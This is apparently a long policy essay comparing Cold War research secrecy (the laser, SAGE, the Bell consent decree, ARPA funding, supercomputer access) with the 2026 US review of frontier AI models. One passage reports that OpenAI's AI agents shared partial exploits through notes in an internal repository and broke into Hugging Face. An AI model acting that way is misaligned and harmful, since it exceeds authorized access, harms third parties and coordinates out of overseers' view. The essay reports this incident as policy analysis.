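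The government refused Gould a clearance because of his past involvement with communists, though he had thought more about the laser than anyone else at TRG. It also confiscated his notebooks and kept them classified for three years, though he had made copies, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Gould stayed at TRG, but the other physicists could not tell him their results, which hobbled the project, according to The Independent.

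The threat of secrecy led Bell Laboratories to publish its work on the gas laser sooner. Managers worried that the Pentagon would classify all laser research, so they encouraged Ali Javan, who was working on a gas laser, to describe the work at a conference in June 1959 and in a journal, as Hecht recounts in *The Discovery of the Laser*.

Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories, part of a large military contractor, learned about the other groups' difficulties at an open conference that September. The Office of Naval Research sponsored the meeting, and the Soviet laser physicist Nikolai Basov attended. Schawlow had dismissed pink ruby as a laser material, partly because of a measurement that put its efficiency at about 1 percent. Maiman distrusted the figure, remeasured the efficiency and found it was close to 100 percent. On May 16, 1960, Maiman and an assistant, Irnee D'Haenens,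 produced the first laser light by firing a photographic flashlamp around a small ruby rod. Hughes had funded the project itself, so Maiman could publish.

Within three weeks of Hughes's announcement in July, TRG built a ruby laser from press reports. It evidently had the necessary equipment and skill, and might have built a laser sooner if Gould had been in the laboratory. But secrecy cannot fully explain why TRG lost to Maiman, because Columbia and Bell worked in the open and also lost. Columbia's group had chosen potassium vapor, which darkened the glass and attacked the seals.

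The secrecy at TRG probably did not delay civilian lasers for long, since other groups had built five kinds by the end of 1960. It could have done so if TRG had been the only group trying to build one. Even some military users found the secrecy inconvenient. In 1960 an Army research office that wanted to use lasers to mark targets for guided missiles asked for TRG's work to be declassified. But Hecht, in *The Birth of the Laser Industry*, lists military contracts among the reasons Hughes and TRG got a head start in selling lasers.

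### IBM and the SAGE air-defense system

SAGE was a network of computers that combined radar reports to guide fighter aircraft toward Soviet bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed it and chose IBM in 1952 to engineer and build the computers. The first center began operating in 1958. The work brought IBM roughly $500 million during the 1950s, when few civilian customers could afford a large computer.

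Through its work on SAGE, IBM learned to mass-produce magnetic-core memory, which stores each bit of data in a tiny magnetized ring. Jay Forrester of MIT had described the idea in a physics journal in 1951, so IBM did not need it declassified. By the mid-1950s, IBM was selling commercial computers that used core memory. MIT had a patent on Forrester's design, for which IBM paid $13 million in 1964. IBM also drew on SAGE when it built Sabre, a reservation system that connected American Airlines' ticket agents to a central computer.

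The Air Force kept operational details secret but let engineers describe the general design of SAGE at a public computer conference in 1957. An enemy could learn how the system worked in principle, but not the tactics or the weak points of a particular center. This was close to what a well-written classification list was supposed to achieve.

It is unclear how much of IBM's later success came from SAGE, since the company already dominated the market for punched-card machines and had a large sales force. Mowery, an economist who studies technology policy, argues that federal research money and purchases were not enough to develop such technologies, and that patent and antitrust policy also affected how widely companies adopted them. In 1956, IBM and AT&T each accepted an antitrust settlement that required the company to license its patents.

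### The Bell consent decree

The government had sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric. The January 1956 settlement, a consent decree, let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of other industries. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of all those in force in the United States.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often other companies cited Bell's patents. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical class that had received as many early citations. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more often than expected from the comparison. The increase began a year before the decree, probably because AT&T had proposed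 similar terms in 1954.

Young and small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, and everyone else by only about 6 percent. Companies that already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell, such as General Electric and RCA, showed no increase, which makes it more likely that the free licenses caused the change. Citations also didn't increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T's local telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric, so a rival with a free license still had hardly anyone to sell to.

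Citations to Bell's transistor patents rose much more, and did so before the decree. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021), other companies' citations to 72 patents from Bell's transistor group rose by about 135 percent after the 1952 licensing, relative to similar patents. Cutting the royalties to zero in 1956 added little, so access seems to have mattered more than price. Companies that had attended either symposium increased their citations about sixfold, but they were few, and about two-thirds of the extra citations came from companies that had attended neither. Many engineers could apparently learn enough from the patents and Bell's published manuals. The larger increase among attendees suggests that the teaching helped too, although Bell and the services had invited people who were likely to use what they learned.

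It is hard to find a fair comparison for an invention as important as the transistor, so Nagler and colleagues also compared different users of the same patents and found similar results. They could not tell whether licensing led to additional inventions or only made inventions happen sooner.

Neither study measures the effect of ending government secrecy. The patents were already public, so an engineer in 1950 could read about the transistor but needed Bell's permission to sell one. Licensing removed that legal barrier, and the symposia provided know-how. Secrecy would have stopped the engineer from reading about the transistor. Nagler and colleagues excluded 27 of the group's patents because wartime secrecy orders had delayed their publication. The 17 percent gain from the decree also cannot be compared with the loss that de Rassenfosse and colleagues found, because they did not count citations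 to the secret patents themselves.

If the Pentagon had classified the transistor in 1948, a free license would have been useful only to companies with clearances, like the guests at the 1951 briefing. Makers of hearing aids, the first important civilian product to use transistors, would probably have had to wait, as would Sony, which licensed the patents in the 1950s and sold more than 1.5 million pocket radios.

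### Why these companies could publish

Military demand supported the early transistor industry. By 1952 Western Electric and a few other companies had made about 90,000 transistors of the first type and sold them mainly to the military, according to History of Computer Communications. The services wanted more than one supplier, so they had a reason to let Bell teach its competitors. The government was also still a large customer for lasers in 1980, with about 60 percent of the market. But a main buyer can also insist on secrecy, as ARPA did with TRG.

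Bell could afford to teach competitors because it had a protected telephone monopoly, which no frontier AI laboratory has. Regulators let AT&T earn a return on its investment, and most of its income did not depend on selling transistors. Bell's research staff doubled from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960, despite the decree. Jack Morton, who led Bell's transistor development, also expected Bell to benefit from other companies' improvements.

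The monopoly survived partly because of Bell's secret work. Bell ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Defense Department helped Bell get the antitrust case frozen during the Korean War. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, later wrote that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation", as Watzinger and colleagues recount. The lawsuit also gave Bell a reason to share. Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Laboratories, wanted to show that Bell was sharing willingly, according to PBS.

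Patents let Bell publish its work on the transistor and still charge companies to use it, because a competitor had to sell a physical product that Bell could examine for infringement. Patents protected manufacturing methods less well, which helps explain why Bell withheld those methods until companies had paid.

Hughes had no monopoly to support its research, so protected income was not essential. Bromberg points out that scientists were scarce in the 1950s and that companies recruited them by offering the freedom to choose their own projects. Hughes also wanted credit for the laser before Columbia could claim it, so its managers urged Maiman to publish quickly. When a leading American physics journal rejected his paper, he sent a shorter one to *Nature*.

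## Funding computing and AI openly for military ends

ARPA classified TRG's laser project in 1959, but in 1962 it began funding computing research that universities could publish. By 1964 it was spending more on computer science than all other federal agencies combined, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Pentagon classified very little of the research, even though it needed computers for air defense, codebreaking and weapons design.

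### How the Navy and ARPA chose research

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), founded in 1946 to continue the wartime partnership with scientists, paid for mathematics, conferences and publications as well as machines. John von Neumann built a computer in Princeton partly with ONR money, and government laboratories and companies widely copied the design. ONR also funded Whirlwind, the MIT computer that led to the SAGE air defense system. By 1949, according to the historian Paul Edwards, Whirlwind was taking nearly 65 percent of ONR's budget for mathematics research. ONR planned to cut the project sharply, but the Air Force kept it going for air defense.

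ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962, after President Kennedy called for better systems for commanding military forces. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, cared more about scientific merit than immediate military use. He chose J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively, to lead the office and rarely interfered.

IPTO's directors chose their own successors, so Licklider's aims lasted through the 1960s. Most program managers were academics on two-year tours who knew the field and the people in it. A manager with a good idea had to convince only the heads of IPTO and ARPA. Unlike the National Science Foundation (NSF), the office did not use outside peer review. It preferred teams to individuals and concentrated its money at a few universities, such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Robert Taylor, who took over in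 1966, left small improvements to the armed services and looked for "an order of magnitude difference".

Contracts ran for several years, long enough for a student to finish a doctorate. Researchers published their results, and IPTO brought its contractors together every year to present and debate them. It held separate meetings for graduate students. Though the military paid for them, these meetings were much like the "invisible colleges" that Soviet writers envied.

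The largest early project was Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Its main purpose was time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have sole use of it. It also supported Marvin Minsky's research on artificial intelligence. ARPA justified the project to the military as work on command and control, but according to Norberg and O'Neill's history of IPTO, Licklider told interviewers that he had wanted "interactive computing" and a new way of thinking about computers.

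IPTO's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970, according to the National Research Council. From 1976 to 1995, the Defense Department provided about 60 percent of federal funding for computer science research and more than 75 percent of that for electrical engineering. Federal agencies paid for about 70 percent of university research in computer science. The military share was smaller in basic computer science research, where the NSF generally spent at least as much as the Pentagon.

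### Why the Pentagon kept so little of it secret

Much of the research was years away from any weapon, and at first IPTO's whole computing budget counted as basic research. However, Norberg (1997) wrote in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* that the office chose its programs to solve bottlenecks in command and control, so its managers had military problems in mind even when the answers were distant. Research far from any weapon was also not always open, as TRG's laser project had shown. By the early 1970s more than half of IPTO's budget was for applied research, yet in 1972 ARPA publicly demonstrated its computer network, the ARPANET, in Washington.

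The Pentagon also wanted a commercial computer industry that it could buy from. The best evidence is a program on very large scale integrated circuits (VLSI), which began in 1978. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, did not classify the results or restrict publication. But Robert Kahn, who started the program, said in 1990 that researchers understood they should wait about a year before publishing and meanwhile share results with the program's other contractors, so that American companies would benefit before foreign ones. This motive may have been weaker in IPTO's early years. ARPA held conferences on time-sharing for universities and companies in the 1960s, but Kahn recalled that before he became director the agency had left technology transfer to the market.

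Open funding trained many more people than a secret program could have. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995. The share going to foreign students without permanent residence rose from 20 percent in the early 1970s to 40 percent in the 1980s, and few of them could have worked on classified projects. These figures show what openness made possible, but they are weaker evidence of what officials intended in 1962.

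MIT and Stanford still ran large secret laboratories in 1962, so the policy of open funding cannot have begun out of fear that universities would refuse secret work. That fear may help explain why the policy lasted after the campus bans of 1969, although even then a computer science department that turned down the Pentagon would have lost one of its two main sources of research money.

Finally, officials could classify a weapon without classifying the computer science behind it. ARPA mostly left finished systems to the Army, Navy and Air Force, which could impose whatever secrecy they needed. It also did so because the services would have resented ARPA developing systems on their territory. This division may not have been designed to protect openness, but it made openness much easier for the Pentagon to accept. Together with the wish for trained people and a strong industry, it explains the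 policy better than the research's distance from weapons does.

### Secret codebreaking and demands for military relevance

Codebreaking was the main part of computing that stayed secret. In 1946 two engineers who had worked on codes for the Navy helped found Engineering Research Associates in Minnesota, and the Navy moved its own computing laboratory there. The NSA later paid IBM to improve magnetic-core memory and develop supercomputer designs. Some of the expertise still reached civilian industry. Seymour Cray, who had his first job at Engineering Research Associates, later designed the supercomputers that universities wanted in the 1980s.

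The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 put more pressure on open research by requiring military-funded projects to have a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". Some program managers thought they could comply by rewriting their project descriptions. The amendment did not last long as law, but the National Research Council concluded that it and the political mood behind it made military agencies favor research with quicker results.

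The NSF took over some of the basic research. Its computing office increased spending on such work from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, but this did not fully replace the military cuts. In 1975 the Pentagon's funding for mathematics and computer science fell to its lowest level in two decades. The amendment changed what the Pentagon would pay for but did not require researchers to keep their results secret, so a project could be plainly useful to the military and still be open.

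### Two chip programs and Strategic Computing

The VHSIC program, which had alarmed the five university presidents in 1981, was both militarily relevant and restricted. Congress was partly responsible for the restrictions. Physics Today reported that in the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 1980, Congress directed that the research be treated as sensitive enough to control under ITAR. DARPA's VLSI program accepted research with only an indirect connection to defense and gave its researchers much more freedom.

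DARPA's spending on VLSI rose from less than $15 million in 1979 to more than $93 million in 1982. It supported new processor designs at Berkeley and Stanford, and a Stanford workstation that became the first product of Sun Microsystems. It also paid for a service that let researchers send in a chip design over the ARPANET and get the finished chip back in 4 to 10 weeks. More than 360 institutions had used the service by 1989.

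The Pentagon spent more than $900 million on VHSIC in the 1980s, but few of the new chips reached military systems. Secrecy was probably not the main reason VHSIC did worse than the more open VLSI program, although the contrast looks like a strong case for openness. VHSIC was supposed to speed up the use of commercial technology in weapons, and the military's slow purchasing process was a large obstacle. VLSI researchers could also succeed by selling a computer to other universities, without waiting for the Air Force to put it in an aircraft.

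The Strategic Computing program, announced in 1983, brought AI much closer to weapons. DARPA planned to spend $600 million on it, partly in response to a Japanese government program to build advanced computers. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe Kahn as the program's visionary and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, as its salesman. The program had three demonstration projects: a vehicle to cross rough country by itself, a system to respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands, and software to advise naval commanders in battle. Edwards observed that the program was the first proposal to give AI a central role in military equipment and command.

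Nearly half the money went directly to companies. DARPA's managers wanted to create an AI industry as well as military systems, so the program continued the policy of supporting commercial technology. It also set schedules for breakthroughs. Some AI researchers later called the 1980s "years of distraction" because the demonstrations had tied them to overly specific promises. Others worried that their programs might eventually control robot weapons. As the research moved toward finished systems and into companies, the arguments that had kept campus research open applied to less of the work.

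### The dispute over supercomputers

In 1985 officials tried to control who could use supercomputers, even for unclassified research. The term then meant a machine that could do more than 100 million arithmetic operations a second. The State Department counted 65 American-made supercomputers in the United States, excluding the Pentagon's. Government agencies had 29, private owners 30, and universities only 6. The NSF was about to spend $200 million on new centers at Cornell, Princeton, the University of Illinois and the University of California at San Diego to give thousands of researchers access.

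The restrictions grew out of an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. Officials had decided in March 1984 to seek a common policy, and Japan agreed to require foreign buyers to deny access to citizens of the communist countries subject to COCOM controls. According to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified secret papers, American negotiators had to explain why the United States had no such rule at home, and they replied that the matter was under review. By August 1985 Japan had refused three dozen visa applications under the policy.

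Before the review was finished, the NSF wrote a clause into its agreements with the four new centers to bar citizens of China and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact countries. The universities refused to sign. Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* describes the compromise that followed, a promise to obey whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the Princeton center accepted it, though Princeton reserved the right to withdraw if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell still objected, so the NSF dropped the clause for them, but its general counsel warned that the NSF would have to enforce any policy the president signed.

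In late July the Pentagon said it would try to keep Soviet-bloc students and scholars off nearly every supercomputer in the country, as Sanger reported in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985). Officials conceded that the government had never before tried to set such broad rules on foreigners' access to unclassified research or equipment.

Classification was poorly suited to controlling access because the centers did no secret work. Officials worried mainly that a visitor would bring a problem from home, such as a weapon design or a code to break, and leave with the answer. Even a harmless project could produce militarily useful results. Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for computer time to model the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere. Donald Goldstein, a Pentagon official, saw an "obvious spillover" between such a study and the effects of a nuclear explosion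 on an American target, according to Sanger's *Curb on Campus Computers* (1985).

An interagency committee met on August 12 to consider three policies for university and private machines.

| Policy | How it would work | A drawback officials listed |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The government would refuse visas or add conditions to them | It would end cooperation on harmless projects |
| No access, with exceptions | Officials would decide individual cases | It would burden the government and annoy universities and companies |
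| Indirect access | Computer centers would screen and monitor visitors' programs | Center managers would have to enforce the rules |

Officials generally agreed in the State Department papers that Soviet-bloc scientists were unlikely to do direct military or intelligence work on an American computer if they thought someone was watching, which is a good argument for monitoring. But the same officials wrote that easy indirect access for these scientists in the United States would make it "impossible" to keep full restrictions on foreign sales. The strict policy was therefore based partly on the need to treat American computing centers like foreign customers, not only on the danger at the centers.

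The Energy Department and the White House science office doubted that danger, saying they had not been briefed on it and that the facts supporting restrictions were not well developed. The committee postponed a decision, even on the government's own machines, but agreed to consult universities, with "no access" as the starting proposal.

Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon's main advocate of a ban on foreigners' use of these computers, argued that it made no sense to let them use machines in the United States that the government would not export to their countries. University officials replied that visitors could not get enough computer time for a large military calculation and would not risk revealing one. They also refused to police visitors. In 1982 Stanford had canceled a visit by a Soviet robotics expert because it would not enforce the State Department's restrictions on him.

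To estimate how many people a ban would affect, the NSF checked the names of 700 lead researchers and found two Czech citizens, according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*. This suggests that a ban would have disrupted few projects, but also that there was little access to control. The check did not cover students or visitors, who were probably more likely to come from the countries concerned.

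On September 27 the NSF's director, Erich Bloch, proposed security measures in place of a ban. Staff would watch the machines around the clock, and every user would need a password. The centers would record computer use by the millisecond and give the NSF lists of users, which intelligence agencies could see. Most projects would have to pass peer review, though Soviet-bloc students could have small amounts of computer time under a professor's supervision.

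Bloch's plan dealt well with intruders and with users who used too much computing time. It was less reliable against an approved user who disguised a military calculation as ordinary physics, because records of computing time do not show a calculation's purpose. Bloch admitted that misuse by authorized people was the greater concern, but expected colleagues to notice it. Bryen wanted visa restrictions and doubted that the government could manage exceptions meaningfully.

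Reagan signed NSDD-189 six days before Bloch's letter. It protected the "conduct" of fundamental research, which seems to include running a program at an NSF center. Officials could have tried to use its exception for statutes, since they already controlled foreign sales under the Export Administration Act. But a visitor who runs a program in Illinois does not obviously receive an export. Commerce's 2026 order against Anthropic's models had the same difficulty.

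On November 3, the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, called the proposed limits an "unprecedented intrusion" into academic freedom. In December officials were still weighing Bloch's measures against stricter ones. They also had to decide how to treat companies that rented out computer time. Pamela Smith, a State Department official, said that controlling campus machines but not commercial ones "just wouldn't make sense".

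By March 1986 all four centers were operating, and no national policy on access appears to have been in force. Physics Today reported that researchers could reach the machines through the ARPANET and other networks. The NSF had told the August meeting that there were too many remote terminals to secure them all.

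## Applying the settlement to privately funded AI laboratories

NSDD-189 covers federally funded research, so most of the work at a frontier AI laboratory falls outside it. Officials could still copy its approach, which is to decide before work starts whether research needs classification and to leave it open if it doesn't. That approach suited American science in 1985 because the government funded the research, scientists published it, agencies approved each project in advance, products came much later, and universities did much of the work. Frontier laboratories differ on all five points, though only partly on publication.

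### Comparing a laboratory with a university grant

American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and universities spend together, according to *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president by the director of the White House science office. The figure covers all industries, but private money also pays for most frontier AI. The government buys AI services from the laboratories, including for classified systems, but those contracts pay for the use of a model, not the research behind it. Officials therefore have no research grant to attach conditions to or withdraw.

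The laboratories publish some kinds of results and keep others private. They have described some embarrassing failures in detail. In August 2026, two OpenAI security researchers told a conference about the events that led the company's AI agents to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) recounted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which grew into a kind of message board for sharing partial exploits. Laboratories also publish scientific results from their models, such as Anthropic's attack on HAWK. But the leading American companies generally keep the weights and training details of their best models private. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the weights of many of theirs.

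Under the directive's definition, a conference talk by OpenAI resembles fundamental research, while a training method the company keeps secret is proprietary. If OpenAI stopped publishing its safety findings, they would become proprietary too, although they would be no more dangerous.

A university learns about restrictions before it accepts a grant and can turn the money down, but a privately funded laboratory has no such opportunity. Under a government review framework completed in August 2026, companies can submit new models for testing before release. Officials encouraged them to do so as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and by then a company has already paid for the training. A company can ask earlier whether a model under development would qualify, but the threshold is classified and officials decide whom to tell.

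The step from research to product is also much shorter. When a laboratory tries a new method on a large model, the experiment produces weights that the company may soon be able to sell. Kratsios argues that research in general now moves back and forth between fundamental and applied work. The Pentagon's working test for fundamental research looks at the budget category and at whether a university does the work on campus. That test would not help here, because a privately funded training run has no federal budget category and does not take place on a university campus.

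*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, names no university among the frontier AI developers. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead, and also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Universities defended openness by turning down work that required secrecy, but a company that wants to sell its model has less reason to refuse. When the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", but the company complied. Companies have some influence over how long a review lasts, because officials fear losing time to China, but companies have little reason to use that influence to defend publication.

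NSDD-189 still covers university AI research funded by federal grants. *Reclaiming the Future* (2025), a paper on American computing research, recommends that Congress and the administration reaffirm the directive and opposes any new "sensitive but not classified" label. It cites a 2019 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, which argued against restricting access to particular areas of fundamental research. Reaffirming the directive would help a professor who studies neural networks on a federal grant, but not a researcher running the same experiments at Anthropic.

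### The Corson criteria with China in place of the Soviet Union

The Corson panel's four criteria concern the technology and the adversary, regardless of who funded the research, so an official can apply them directly to a private laboratory's work. The hardest criterion to apply is whether China could get the same technology elsewhere, including from its own laboratories.

In August 2026 open models, including Chinese ones, did not yet match the top American models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026), though Nolan described the Chinese releases as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. By December the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the American frontier by some months. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still scored 81 percent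 on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33 percent (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Moonshot made the weights public on November 4.

Official evidence on the gap may be getting harder to find, which would make it harder for outsiders to check what officials say about China's progress. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models where appropriate. But the national cyber director has since told the center to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, a weak source for such a claim.

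The table applies the criteria to the weights of a leading American model, a hypothetical method that halves the computing needed for training, and an account of a failed safety test like OpenAI's.

| Criterion | Model weights | Unpublished training method | Safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving field with quick applications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct military use, or a dual-use production technique | Yes, if the model is good at hacking | Yes, a production technique | No |
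| Significant military gain for China soon | Probably | Unclear | Unlikely |
| No other source | Yes, for some months | Hard to know | Depends on the finding |
| Result | Restrict for a time | Disputed | Leave open |

The case for protection is strongest for model weights. A model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 has an obvious military use, and a Chinese agency that stole its weights could run it at once if it had enough chips. The case for guarding those weights lasts until a Chinese laboratory can supply an equivalent, which would take some months given the gap between American and Chinese laboratories in late 2026. The American company's next model might then qualify for protection, so officials would have to repeat the test with each release. Even a few months of protection can be valuable if companies use the time to find and fix flaws in their own software.

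The training method resembles the chip-manufacturing step that the panel considered a gray area. It could help Chinese companies a great deal, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. But the military gain is less direct, since China would still have to train a better model and find a military use for it. Officials also couldn't easily tell whether a Chinese laboratory had already discovered the method and kept it secret. In 1982 they could at least check Swedish and Swiss journals for results that American scientists were about to publish.

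OpenAI's account of its agents describes neither a weapon nor a production technique, so it would stay open under the panel's rules. Other safety findings could be restricted under the same rules. A working method for bypassing a model's filters, for example, might give any user a tool for cyberattacks until the company fixed the problem. During that time, it could meet all four criteria for restriction, unless weaker models could already do the same things, as Anthropic said of the bypass that led to the June export order. Delaying publication briefly while the company fixed the problem would avoid most of this danger.

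The panel's remedies are harder to apply to private laboratories than its criteria are, because officials cannot use research contracts or ordinary classification to restrict a method that a company discovered with its own money. A method is also much harder to contain than a file of model weights, because employees can remember it when they change jobs.

### What governs the laboratories now

AI laboratories keep most of their training methods as trade secrets. They have no monopoly like Bell's, so a laboratory that published a cheaper method would mostly help its rivals. A laboratory can sue an employee who takes a method, but it can also publish the method whenever it likes, so its interest in secrecy only partly overlaps with the government's.

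Company safety policies, such as Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos 5, determine which models the public can use. Scientists have restrained themselves like this before. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that physicists began withholding papers before the Second World War because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. One unpublished report indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. Those physicists gave up credit for their discoveries, whereas a company that withholds a method also protects its business, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or commercial interest matters more. A company can also change its policy, and limiting public release does not stop it from using the model internally. Nolan identified such internal use as a blind spot in many earlier proposals.

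A June 2026 government memorandum told the defense secretary, the head of the NSA and other officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on ways to stop adversaries from stealing or replicating frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

### The review framework

The main new control is a review before release, which President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic had announced in April how capable its Mythos model was at hacking. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

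1. A developer asks whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

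The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It left the details to a framework, which officials finished by August 1 but have not published.

Axios learned some of the framework's contents from people briefed on the White House's meetings with companies on August 4. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Several offices would take part in reviewing these models. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and the developer's employees would have limited access.

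Open models are exempt from the review, according to both Axios and Dahlkamp and colleagues. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described a narrower exemption that covers only open-weight models made by American companies. Nolan pointed out that a general exemption would leave the Chinese models that worry Washington most outside the review. A voluntary American program probably couldn't have brought in Moonshot anyway. The exemption matters more for an American company that trains a model good enough to qualify and plans to release the weights, because officials could never recall them.

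### The government's reasons and the critics' case

The White House said the process would help secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defenses. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that the White House denied it was overseeing all new models and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days for review, because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said 30 days would let laboratories take part "without delaying new model releases".

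Officials have said less about why they will not publish the framework. The order classifies the test of cyber capabilities but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and an adversary could learn which abilities the NSA fears. Those reasons don't apply to the general rules for taking part.

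Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signers included groups as politically different as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. The groups accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but argued that the public needs to know the standards for a process that could restrict its access to new models, and that Congress needs the framework while it writes its own rules. They also warned that sharing the rules with only the largest companies would strengthen those companies' hold on the market.

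Smaller companies have some reason to worry. The White House generally left them and open-source developers out of its discussions, according to a Semafor report cited by Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

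Other critics doubt that the review is voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that the June export order, issued ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, showed companies what could happen if they did not cooperate. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", Nolan reported. The GPT-5.6 case supports these critics, since OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and in July waited for approval before a broad launch. But one company's compliance does not show that officials would punish a refusal, and OpenAI had its own reasons for staying on good terms with them.

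In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls the recent steps toward secrecy "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and attributes them to ordinary company decisions and hurried officials. If so, clearer rules might solve much of the problem. But whatever the officials' motives, companies can't hold them to rules that only a few companies have seen.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It also wanted to know the legal authority for the review and which companies were taking part. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later that month it narrowed its request.

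The government answered in a letter on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the AI framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Most of the others are messages telling laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

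The government cited the act's national security exemption, among others, for withholding the framework, and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or perhaps only part of it is classified. The government has not publicly explained the discrepancy. Its use of the exemptions for internal deliberations and confidential business information is easier to understand, though they would not obviously cover a final set of rules.

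No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions by early December 2026, and the framework is still unpublished.

### Proposals for a new settlement

An exemption for safety research would come closest to extending NSDD-189 to companies. The government would promise not to restrict findings about how models fail or how to prevent those failures, whoever paid for the research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal, but it asks companies, rather than the government, not to sue or suspend outside researchers who test models in good faith. An official could object that a company might label almost any research "safety", and that a filter bypass helps attackers as well as defenders. Supporters could respond by proposing to exempt most findings immediately and allow a short, fixed delay for those that contain a working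 attack. The exemption would not require companies to disclose anything, so it would protect only what they choose to publish.

Some proposals concentrate on protecting model weights rather than restricting ideas. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2025) would tie federal help for advanced AI infrastructure to security requirements, including those that Pentagon contractors follow for controlled unclassified information (CUI). This would give the government some of the leverage that a research contract provides, because companies that wanted the help would have to accept the terms. The institute also wants the government to support American open-source AI, so it does not treat all weights as secret. It concedes that existing standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, and wants the government to help with personnel screening, monitoring and security tests.

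A harder problem for this approach is that China could catch up without stealing weights, by finding the same methods or training on an American model's answers. Supporters can reply that either route takes time and that delay is all the Corson panel expected from restrictions. Controls on weights also place little burden on researchers, who can still discuss their ideas with foreign colleagues.

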